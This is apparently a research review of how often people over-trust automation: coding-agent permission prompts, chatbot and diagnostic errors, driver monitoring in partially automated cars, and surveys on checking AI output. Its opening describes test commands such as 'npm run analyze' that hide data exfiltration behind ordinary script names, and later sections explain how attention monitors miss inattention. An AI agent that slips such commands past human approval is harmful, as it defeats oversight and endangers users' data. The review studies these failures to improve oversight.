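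Players missed one command, "npm run analyze", 64.7% of the time. It runs whatever script the project stores under the name "analyze", and here the script sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script in the agent's history just above the prompt, so a player who read the history could have seen this. Together, three threats hidden behind ordinary script names were missed 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other threats that sent data out or ran unknown code.

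A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a player who denies every command catches every threat. In the game, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Players blocked one routine command, which clears out old build files, 45% of the time. Seven percent of players approved every prompt.

Those extremes suggest that people differ a lot in how carefully they read, although a run had only about ten commands, so some of the variation is luck. The 40,000 runs may also include many by the same people, who would have learned the threats. The game spread through Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, so its players probably knew more about dangerous commands than the average user of a coding agent.

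### Why the two catch rates are so far apart

The gap between 66.3% and 13.6% understates the difference between the game and Anthropic's test. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, so a closer comparison for its 13.6% is the 88.3% of obviously destructive commands that players of the game caught.

Attention probably explains much of the difference. The players only had to judge commands, and the game had warned them about threats. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each prompt interrupted it. Differences in stakes explain less, because neither group risked real damage, although the players lost points for mistakes.

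Threats were also far more common in the game, where they made up about 34% of the commands. A tester who had answered 50 harmless prompts had seen no threats. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* credits Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues with the first studies of it in visual search, the study of how people look for things. Later research found it in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success.

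Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect with a planted-error test. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old breast X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. Counting the planted X-rays, about 1% of those the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 X-rays in one sitting, knowing it was a study, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during normal work.

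The radiologists also raised fewer false alarms when cancer was rare (on 20% of the healthy X-rays instead of 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. The pattern suggests that people demand stronger evidence before reporting something they rarely see, and stop searching sooner, rather than simply becoming sleepy. Evans and colleagues point out that this behavior is usually sensible, because most apparent sightings of a very rare thing are mistakes.

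The effect can be much larger for even rarer items. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

| Test | How common the targets were | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
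| Breast X-rays, study session | 50% | 88% |
| Breast X-rays, normal work | about 1% | 70% |
| Airport game, commoner items | over 1% | 92% |
| Airport game, rarest items | under 0.15% | 27% |
| Agent commands, browser game | about 34% | 66% |
| Agent commands, paid testers | one in each session | 13.6% |

Rarity alone probably can't explain the testers' 13.6% catch rate. The radiologists caught 70% of the cancers when only 1% of X-rays showed one, and a dangerous command that appears once in a session of 50 prompts is about twice as common. But the radiologists were looking for cancer, while most testers may not have been looking for anything. High stakes don't guarantee a good catch rate, since the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers even though they believed the planted X-rays belonged to real patients.

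The testers' performance may have declined over a session because they got tired or because they learned that nothing bad ever turns up. In the browser game, players also missed more threats toward the end of a run, even though threats remained common throughout, which suggests tiredness or time pressure. To separate the causes in tests of permission prompts, researchers could keep sessions the same length and vary the number of dangerous commands.

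The X-ray study also suggests a way around the artificial setting. A company could occasionally put a fake dangerous prompt into users' ordinary work, with their consent, where they have their own files to protect, and cancel the command whatever they answer. The fakes would have to be very rare, since frequent ones would put people on guard and raise the catch rate. Evans and colleagues suggest planting known cases as a routine check on screening quality.

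### From a catch rate to a rate of unsafe approvals

People who catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see approve the other 86.4%. The number they approve in practice depends on how many they see, so the table applies the 13.6% catch rate to three assumed shares of dangerous prompts. The third column is for a user who answers 100 prompts a day.

| Share of prompts that are dangerous | Dangerous commands approved per 10,000 prompts | One approved every | Reading pays if the damage would exceed |
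|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.86 | 116 days | $2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.6 | 12 days | $250 |
| 1 in 100 | 86 | 1.2 days | $25 |

All three rows fit a 97% approval rate if users also refuse about 3% of harmless prompts, so we can't tell from the log which row is right. The last row matches the rough estimate of 1% based on Codex's automated reviewer.

A more exact catch rate would change the table very little. The middle row would be 8.3 unsafe approvals with the 17% catch rate from early in a session, 9.5 with the 5% from late in a session, and still 3.4 with the browser game's 66.3%. By contrast, the assumed share of dangerous prompts changes the result a hundredfold. The catch rate also depends on that share. If dangerous prompts are as rare as 1 in 10,000, the low-prevalence effect may push the catch rate below 13.6%.

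The last column connects the catch rate to over-delegation. It is based on the assumptions that reading a prompt takes ten seconds, that the user's time is worth $90 an hour and that a careful reader catches every dangerous command. Each reading then costs 25 cents. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, reading them all is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would do more than $2,500 of damage. In the testers' environment nothing could go wrong, so arguably none of the 86.4% who approved the command were over-delegating.

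### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Outside coding, the planted mistake is usually a wrong answer. Researchers count how many people accept it, which is the laboratory definition of over-reliance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

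A control group of 121 people solved puzzles alone, and the other 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. When people consulted it on a puzzle and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time.

The 79.8% figure covers only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot. They did so on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798). Many of them would have been wrong anyway, since the control group solved only 45.8% of the puzzles. People with a faulty chatbot solved 31.5%, a loss of 14.3 percentage points. If the chatbot made no difference to people who didn't consult it, the loss was about 27 points on the puzzles where they did (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

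So people accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot, but only about a third of those replaced an answer they would otherwise have got right. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, far more often than people had reason to expect on short puzzles, so relying on it may have been a sensible habit that worked badly in this experiment. But despite the errors, people with access to the chatbot were more confident in their answers than the control group (77.0% against 65.3%). In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right, but faulty advice still lowered their accuracy.

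Doctors make similar mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The other 22, the control group, got recommendations without errors.

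The control group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the group with errors. The trial didn't measure how many physicians followed each error, but we can make a rough estimate. Half of the cases contained errors, so if the whole 14.4-point gap came from those cases, accuracy there fell by about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If they accounted for all of the loss, the errors misled them in about 41% of the cases with errors (29 ÷ 0.7). Using the trial's estimate of the gap adjusted for other differences, 18.3 points, would raise the 41% to about 52%.

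### Checking and still missing the error

Planted errors tend not to look like the AI's ordinary errors, and researchers can plant as many as they like. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead used an AI system's own mistakes. They had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, see the system's answer with its sources, and then keep or change their own. Each physician's first answer served as the comparison, so the study had no separate control group.

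In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians gave up their right answer in 17 of those 48, or 35% (95% confidence interval 22% to 49%). That is well below Shaw and Nave's 79.8%, but these physicians had already committed to a right answer, while many people in the puzzle experiment didn't have one.

These physicians had checked the sources, because the researchers asked them to judge whether each one supported the AI's answer. They gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when they thought at least one source supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25 when they thought none did. A misleading source seems to have persuaded people who were looking at the evidence, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

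People also miss an AI's mistakes in code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced work with silent defects, meaning errors that cause no visible failure. The researchers tracked where people looked and what they did. People who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

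Researchers can separate these cases from plain inattention by recording what people do. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people. Those who accepted more of it tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole sections. But some hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted the false information. Participants were told to use the chatbot and had too little time to manage without it, so the share who accepted its errors would be weak evidence of how often people do so in ordinary use.

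### Students who ignored good advice

Tests in which the AI is always wrong can only detect people trusting it too much. If the AI is sometimes right, a test can also measure how often people reject good advice. In the dermatology study, the AI was right and the physician wrong in 171 decisions, and the physician failed to adopt the right answer in 61 of them (36%). Physicians accepted bad advice at a similar rate (35%), but this led to only 17 wrong answers because the AI was usually right when they disagreed. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with the AI's help.

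Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. In the autumn of 2023, they gave university students access to ChatGPT during short science, mathematics and economics quizzes. They studied 315 conversations, each about one quiz question, by 182 students. Students got the question wrong after ignoring correct and relevant advice in 46 conversations, and after following wrong or irrelevant advice in only 14. They conclude that the students did not over-rely on AI.

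The counts don't support that conclusion, because ChatGPT gave good advice far more often than bad:

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Student followed it | Student ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 81 (38%) |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 45 (96%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

Students followed wrong advice nearly as often as good advice, so they weren't very good at telling the two apart. They ignored good advice and failed in 46 of 212 conversations (22%), and followed wrong advice and failed in 13 of 56 (23%). The counts measure which error loses students more marks, and the rates measure how readily students accept a wrong answer.

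The labels are a weak point. The AI model GPT-4o labeled whether ChatGPT's advice was correct and whether the student had followed it, and its labels matched human graders' labels just over 85% of the time. Of the 30 students who followed advice labeled wrong, 17 (57%) got the question right, compared with 65 of the 131 (50%) who followed advice labeled correct. Wrong advice shouldn't help more than correct advice, so some of the advice labeled wrong was probably at least partly right. For example, the labeling rules counted an answer as wrong if ChatGPT contradicted itself, but a student could have followed the correct part.

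The students also did not write down an answer before asking ChatGPT, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded alone. They were new to it, and it had just replaced the classmates they usually worked with in those sessions. Students who have used chatbots for years might follow more of the advice, good and bad.

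## Driver monitoring: how often drivers stop watching the road

Most planted-error tests measure whether a person stopped a mistake, but not how closely the person was looking for one. In a car with partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Driving studies can use a camera to record whether the driver does.

What counts as over-delegation is also fairly clear in driving. Partial automation misses some hazards, and a missed hazard at highway speed can kill someone. Watching the road is little burden apart from the boredom. So a driver who stops watching for more than a moment has nearly always over-delegated, even on a trip where the car handles every hazard.

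The recordings run continuously, so researchers know the total miles or minutes as well as the number of lapses. They also show the same person driving with the system off, which gives researchers a baseline. People eat and pick up their phones in ordinary cars too, so researchers who filmed only automated driving might blame the automation for all of this behavior.

### How a car records attention

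Cars monitor drivers' attention in two main ways. A torque sensor in the steering wheel detects the small turning forces from the driver's hands, which count as a sign of attention. A camera tracks the driver's head and eyes. If the driver seems inattentive, the car displays a message and then adds sounds. Some cars eventually slow down and prevent the driver from turning the driver-assistance system back on (a lockout).

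Monitoring a driver's hands can give a different result from monitoring their eyes. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a text message, or watch the road closely with both hands in their lap. Neither method detects daydreaming.

Measuring attention with a camera also requires deciding how much looking away is too much. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes from 2024 in which Fords using hands-free partial automation hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. In the first crash, the driver looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds, in three short glances between longer looks at the car's central screen. The Ford's monitoring system still rated him as attentive because it timed each look away separately.

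Euro NCAP, a European program that rates the safety of new cars, expects a monitoring system to react when such looks add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The NTSB estimates that this driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, which would have put him over that limit.

In the second crash, the camera system recorded the driver as looking at the road for the last five seconds before impact, although the NTSB thinks she was probably using her phone. The agency found that the system couldn't distinguish the road from an object in the same line of sight. A researcher who relied on Ford's ratings would have counted both drivers as attentive just before they crashed.

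Researchers can avoid some of these problems by installing their own cameras and having trained people label what each driver does. This is slow, so the studies are small.

### One warning every three miles

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people who each used a Tesla Model 3 as their own car for a month. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research group, and at MIT's AgeLab. None of the 14 drivers had used partial automation before. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation system, which at that time monitored drivers only through the steering wheel. (Tesla has since added the cabin camera.)

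Autopilot gave the drivers 3,858 attention warnings. In 72 cases (1.9%), the driver didn't respond in time and the warning escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout. Dividing by the miles gives these rates:

| Event | Number | Per 1,000 Autopilot miles | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention warnings | 3,858 | 317 | 3.2 miles |
| Escalated warnings | 72 | 5.9 | 169 miles |
| Lockouts | 16 | 1.3 | 760 miles |
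| Lockouts, leaving out one driver | 4 | about 0.35 | about 2,800 miles |

The last row leaves out a driver who had 12 of the 16 lockouts. Mueller and colleagues don't give that person's mileage, so the row assumes an equal share, one-fourteenth of the total. Even if this driver had covered a third of all the miles, the other 13 would have had only one lockout every 2,000 miles or so. The average of one lockout every 760 miles is correct, but it probably doesn't describe anyone in the study, because one driver was locked out more often than that and the rest much less often.

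Counting drivers instead of lockouts avoids the problem, because the driver who had 12 lockouts counts only once. Four of the 14 drivers (29%) had at least one lockout, but with so few drivers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 58%. Ordinary warnings were also unevenly spread. Drivers received an average of 276 each, with a standard deviation of 381, which is only possible if a few drivers received far more than the others.

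Mueller and colleagues estimate that initial warnings, the ones that didn't escalate, rose over the month from 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while escalated warnings fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Some drivers had adapted to the reminders, so a count of warnings misses part of their inattention. The video supports this. In the seconds around initial warnings, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first, and the share they spent looking away from both the road and the car's display was 9 points higher. Users of coding agents also seem to grow more trusting with experience.

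But the researchers labeled only the video from shortly before, during and after each warning, so the study can't show what share of a whole journey these drivers spent looking elsewhere.

### Warnings to drivers with a hand on the wheel

A steering sensor can also warn drivers who already have a hand on the wheel, because it registers force and may not detect a light touch. In the Tesla study, the video showed the driver's hands for 3,082 of the initial warnings, and in 1,600 of those (52%) at least one hand was already on the wheel. The same was true of 31 of the 46 escalated warnings with usable video, and of eight of the nine lockouts in which the analysts could see the hands.

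If every warning counted as a lapse, the study would therefore greatly overstate how often drivers let go of the wheel. The mix of warnings also changed. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of the warnings in the first week, but only 43% in the fourth. Combining these shares with the weekly rates gives a rough estimate of each kind:

| | Initial warnings per 1,000 miles | With a hand on the wheel | With both hands off |
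|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 262 | 210 | 52 |
| Week 4 | 331 | 142 | 189 |

Warnings to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose to about 3.6 times their original rate, while the total warning rate rose by only 26%. A company that tracked only the total would have missed most of the change.

Drivers can hold the wheel without paying attention, or watch the road carefully with both hands off. On average, drivers were looking at the road for 77% of the ten seconds before an initial warning. During the warning, that fell to 56%, mainly because they looked at the central display, where the message appears. An unnecessary warning can therefore briefly take an attentive driver's eyes off the road.

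The more serious the event, the more often data is missing on where the driver was looking beforehand. Because of darkness, sunglasses and similar problems, gaze data is missing for 32% of the initial warnings, 58% of the escalated ones and 11 of the 16 lockouts. Some of the drivers without gaze data may have been watching the road but not moving the wheel enough, and others may have been paying no attention at all.

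### Distraction with and without the system

Researchers also need to film people driving without partial automation to find out how much distraction it adds. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. After removing unusable video, the researchers had 138.8 hours of highway driving, or about 8,620 miles. Drivers used Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation system, for about 31.5 of those hours, drove unaided for 86, and used cruise control without automatic steering for the rest.

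Analysts recorded when drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or other object, or operating the car's screen and buttons. They also recorded when both hands were off the wheel, which Volvo's system doesn't allow for long. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into group A (before both updates), group B (between them) and group C (after both). The table shows the share of driving time spent on the distracting activities.

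| Group and half of the month | Driving unaided | Using Pilot Assist | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first half | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, second half | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, first half | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, second half | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, first half | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, second half | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In groups A and B, distraction with Pilot Assist more than tripled from the first half of the month to the second. In group C, it was about twice the unaided level from the start.

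However, the increases in groups A and B are based on very little driving. Group B's 24.7% comes from ten people who used Pilot Assist for a total of about 36 minutes in the second half of the month, so it represents about nine minutes of distraction. A single long distraction by one driver could account for most of that.

The hands-off figures are even less reliable. With Pilot Assist, group A had both hands off the wheel for 0.5% of the time in the first half and 6.2% in the second, compared with 0.3% and 0.6% when driving unaided. But 6.2% of one hour is less than four minutes. In group C, the share with Pilot Assist rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, and drivers in group B almost never took both hands off.

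These few minutes are the basis for the finding in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), an earlier report on the group A drivers, that people were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month with Pilot Assist. IIHS originally put the figure at 12, then recalculated it after finding errors in how analysts had labeled the video. In Reagan and colleagues' later analysis, the odds ratio for Pilot Assist compared with unaided driving in the second half of the month is 17.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.4 to 88. An increase is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

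The overall result depends on how much weight each group gets, as it did with code reviews on GitHub. Across all the hours combined, drivers were distracted about 28.5% of the time with Pilot Assist and 14.6% without it. But group C accounts for 82% of the Pilot Assist hours. If each group counts equally, the shares are 18.0% and 14.3%, and most of the gap disappears.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This was true in the second half of the month. Over the whole month, weighting each half by its hours, only group C was distracted more often with Pilot Assist (32% against 17% without it). Group A was distracted less often with it (11% against 14%), and group B about equally often (11% against 12%).

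Group C may be the best guide to regular users, because the researchers recruited these nine people for their frequent highway driving. But their training also emphasized the system's benefits more, and they had the newest software, so the study can't separate the effects of these differences. The group is also small enough for one person to skew its results. One driver, who sometimes steered with a leg, accounted for 87% of group C's hands-off time with cruise control alone in the second half of the month.

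### How much of the distraction is over-delegation?

Group C's figures could support two rates of over-delegation. If every distracting activity during automated driving counts, the rate is about 32% of driving time. If only the distraction beyond the unaided level counts, it is about 15%, which is the better estimate of what the system adds, because someone who eats at the wheel with or without automation hasn't changed their behavior because of it. The 32% rate is better for estimating how often the car lacks a proper supervisor.

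Both figures are rough because drivers can do something distracting, such as holding a phone or chewing a sandwich, while still watching the road. Drivers in group C held a phone for 9.0% of all driving time and manipulated one, which is more dangerous, for 0.5%. The count also includes pressing buttons on the steering wheel, which drivers may do to adjust Pilot Assist.

Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. If they do so on quiet stretches, where they would have been more distracted anyway, the 15% is too high. It is also too high if they put off eating lunch until the system is on, because then the system only changes when they are distracted. Group C was no less distracted than the other groups when driving unaided, which is weak evidence that drivers were not postponing distractions in this way. Researchers could resolve this by telling drivers at random when to use the system,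 but then they would no longer be observing ordinary use.

Some evidence points the other way. AAA Foundation's *A multi method approach to understanding drivers experiences and behavior* describes experimental drives in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it. The researchers think drivers may have paid more attention to their surroundings. They measured workload with a detection response task, in which drivers react to a repeated signal and slower reactions indicate a heavier load. Drivers who know they are being tested may supervise a car more carefully than they do alone on a familiar commute. The result also fits the first two weeks in groups A and B, when drivers were less distracted with the system than without it.

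### What drivers say they are comfortable with

Surveys reach many more drivers than camera studies do. The best-known figures come from IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), which reports that 53% of regular users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 42% of Tesla's Autopilot and 12% of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The researchers reached 200, 202 and 202 users of the three systems, respectively, by phone and online, according to the journal paper on the survey, *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*.

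These are shares of people, while the Volvo figures are shares of driving time, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose 42% of a group of drivers are comfortable treating the car as self-driving and look away 10% of the time, while the rest never look away. If everyone drives the same amount, the group as a whole looks away 4.2% of the time. If the comfortable drivers look away half the time, that rises to 21%. People can also feel comfortable and still watch the road, or feel uneasy and check their messages anyway.

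In the survey's one question about events, around 40% of the Autopilot and Super Cruise users said that the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and wouldn't restart. This figure is hard to compare with the four in 14 Tesla drivers who had a lockout, because the survey covered everything people could remember and the Tesla study covered one month. IIHS also found that some respondents had confused a temporary suspension with a lockout. Many ProPILOT users said they had never received an attention reminder. They may have been unusually attentive, or the system may rarely have detected their inattention.

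Differences between the systems probably matter too. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), 1,260 owners watched videos of highway scenes and described what they would do. Some owned cars that let the driver steer a little without switching the system off. These owners were 48% less likely than the others to say they would stay hands-free when a truck and trailer were weaving ahead.

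The difference could come from the cars or from the people who buy them, and nobody observed the owners on real roads. Even so, a rate measured in one brand of car may not apply to another. The samples in the Tesla and Volvo studies are also too small, and the methods too different, to show which system people supervise better.

### Crash reports and videos of sleeping drivers

The newest figures cover far more cars, but most of them count incidents without a total to compare them with. Shepardson (2026) reports in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* that NBC News found 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. A driver is counted only if somebody films them and posts the video, so the videos show that the monitoring doesn't always keep people awake, but not how often it fails.

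Since 2021, US carmakers have had to report serious crashes that happen while partial automation is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. No other carmaker had reported more than 99. These counts don't show that Tesla drivers are by far the least attentive, because Tesla's cars send the company data that reveals many crashes automatically. This data was the source of 83% of its reports. Ford, by contrast, learned of one fatal crash from a post on an owners' forum two weeks later, and of another when NTSB investigators asked about it.

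Automatic reporting may not explain the whole gap, though. If Tesla had reported only the crashes it learned of in other ways, it would still have reported about 415 (17% of 2,439), more than four times as many as any other company. Tesla drivers may cover more miles with the system on, but the regulator's database doesn't include those miles, so we can't use it to check.

A crash report also doesn't reliably show whether the driver was paying attention. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps, covering all kinds of driving. It found that drivers had used their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police recorded phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes, so they caught about one in seven cases at best.

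The app data counts any unlocked phone, even one displaying a map, and it comes from volunteers, who may drive more carefully than others. As with the accident reports from coding agents, researchers would also need a comparison with ordinary driving to learn how much phone use raises the risk.

### The records that carmakers keep

Carmakers could run much larger studies than these. After the San Antonio crash, the NTSB obtained data the Ford had transmitted during part of the trip, including its speed, when the driver switched between driving modes and when the system warned him to look at the road. Ford could use such data to calculate warnings per hour of hands-free driving for all drivers whose cars transmit it. Tesla's cars can detect a lockout, so Tesla could in principle count how many drivers have had one. Neither company seems to publish these figures.

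The records have gaps. Ford's transmitted data stopped five and a half minutes before the San Antonio trip ended, apart from some separate alerts, and the same program recorded nothing from the trip that ended in the Philadelphia crash. US law doesn't require carmakers to record whether partial automation was on. In 2017, the NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to make companies report both crashes and the miles people drive with such systems. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021 but still doesn't collect the mileage.

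European rules go further, but they also won't show how often drivers are inattentive. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction. New cars must also record the state of their safety systems during the 30 seconds before a crash. Those records will help investigators understand crashes, but calculating a rate of inattention also requires data from trips without a crash.

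The most useful figure would be the share of time that drivers spend looking away from the road while using automation, compared with the same drivers' share when driving unaided. Carmakers would need to measure gaze the same way in both modes and publish how the figure varies between drivers. An average of 10% alone could mean that all drivers look away occasionally and need better warnings, or that a few look away often and shouldn't have access to the system.

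## Surveys: what people say about checking AI output

Most work with AI leaves no record of whether anyone checked the output. Researchers can track a driver's eyes with a camera, but for ordinary office work, such as an accountant using a chatbot's summary, they mostly have to ask people what they do.

The largest survey on the subject, University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. KPMG is an accounting and consulting firm, but the university's researchers led the design and analysis. Members of online research panels answered the survey between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, according to a summary of the study, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

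A newer survey, Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), comes from a research institute that studies trends in AI, while Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* comes from a company that sells an AI résumé builder. Epoch AI's survey has a better sample because the polling company Ipsos (2026) used a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses, instead of people who volunteer for surveys.

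The table sets these beside two smaller surveys of people who use AI agents to write software.

| Survey and date of answers | Who answered | What they were asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | Employees who use AI | "At your work, how often have you…" relied on AI output without evaluating the information | Never 34%, rarely 24%, sometimes to very often 42% |
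| Resume Now, December 2025 | Some or all of 1,012 employed US adults | Whether they review AI output before using it | Every time 40%, most of the time 25%, only when something seems off 17%, usually trust it as it is 18% |
| Epoch AI, July 2026 | Those of 1,103 employed US adults who use AI for a task | For each of ten tasks, how much they edited the AI's output | Unchanged 6%, minor revisions 60%, more extensive revisions 27%, mostly redone 5% |
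| Wu and colleagues, August–September 2026 | 203 developers | How often they approve seven types of agent action without close review | Often or very often, for at least one type: 64% |
| Salerno and colleagues, 2026 | 107 software practitioners | How they handle permission requests (several answers allowed) | Read carefully 47.7%, skim 33.6%, approve by default 20.6% |

### Two figures of 66%

The University of Melbourne and KPMG report that 66% of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it. Epoch AI reports that workers used 66% of AI outputs as produced or with only minor revisions. The numbers match by coincidence.

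The first 66% is the share of people who gave any answer other than "never", including the 24% who answered "rarely". Like Anthropic's lifetime figure for bypassing permission prompts, it counts a single lapse the same as a daily habit. The share who do it at least sometimes is 42%.

That 66% also leaves out the 27% of employees in the same survey who said they never intentionally use AI at work. If the other 73% all answered the question, about 48% of all employees (0.66 × 0.73) had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

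The second 66% describes editing of AI output, not evaluation. Workers described how much they edited the AI's output for each task, such as analyzing data or maintaining records. Epoch AI calls the figure a share of outputs, but nobody counted individual outputs, so someone who has AI analyze one spreadsheet a month counts as much as someone who has it analyze fifty a day.

This figure also comes from only part of the sample. Epoch AI found that 469 of the 1,103 respondents used AI at least partly for work. The margin of error for that group is between 4 and 5 percentage points, compared with the 3 points that Ipsos gives for the whole sample.

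### "Ever", "how often" and "what share"

The figures wouldn't be comparable even if every survey had asked about the same behavior. In an invented office, ten people use 1,000 AI outputs in a month:

| Workers | Outputs each | Unchecked outputs each | Unchecked outputs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One heavy user | 400 | 240 | 240 |
| Five regular users | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| Four careful users | 50 | 0 | 0 |

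Six of the ten people (60%) have used an output without checking it. Only one (10%) usually does so. Overall, 26% of the outputs went unchecked. A pollster could truthfully report any of these figures as the rate of unchecked AI use in the office.

The share of people who have ever skipped a check also rises the longer they use AI. If someone skips the check on 5% of outputs, independently each time, they have a 66% chance of having skipped at least one after 21 outputs (1 − 0.95²¹), or about a month of work at one output a day. So the 66% alone could mean that everyone checks 95% of the time or that two-thirds of people never check anything.

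The choice of question can reverse a comparison between groups. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that employees with AI training were more likely than others to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% against 46%, combined figures that include people who had done so only rarely). But the trained employees were also more likely to say that they engage critically with AI most of the time or always (53% against 40%). Trained employees may use AI more and so have more chances to misuse it, though the difference in complacent or inappropriate use remained after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI.

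About half of all the employees said they engage critically most of the time or always. This is consistent with the 66%, because someone who evaluates nine outputs in ten belongs in both groups.

In answer to a separate question in the same study, 56% of people said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, including 25% who said this happened rarely. These mistakes may not have come from skipped checks, since people can check an output and miss the error. As few as 22% of people may have reported both mistakes and unevaluated use, which 66% reported (66 + 56 − 100). The 56% also leaves out people who never noticed their mistakes, and people who don't evaluate AI output are less likely to notice them.

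### Unedited doesn't mean unchecked

Epoch AI's survey categorizes AI output by how much people revised it, which doesn't show whether they checked it. If an analyst verified every number in an AI's table and found no errors, the table would count as unchanged, while a table whose title a colleague reworded without looking at the numbers would count as having minor revisions.

Workers used 6% of AI output with no changes. For the other 60 percentage points of the 66%, they made at least a small change, so they presumably read some of the output. AI also usually did only part of the task, and an unedited paragraph in a report that a person mostly wrote is a smaller risk than an entire unedited report.

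If AI improved, the share of output that people edit only lightly would rise even if they checked it as carefully as before, as would approval rates for permission prompts and pull requests. Suppose workers fix every serious error and edit everything else lightly. If a new model cut the share of outputs with a serious error from a third to a sixth, the share edited lightly would rise from about 67% to 83%.

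Pollsters would do better to ask people about the last AI output they used at work, including whether they checked its facts first and what would have happened if it had been wrong. Weighting the answers by how often each person uses AI would give an estimate of the share of outputs that go unchecked. Asking about the consequences of an error would help separate over-delegation from sensible shortcuts, which none of the three surveys of workers tried to do.

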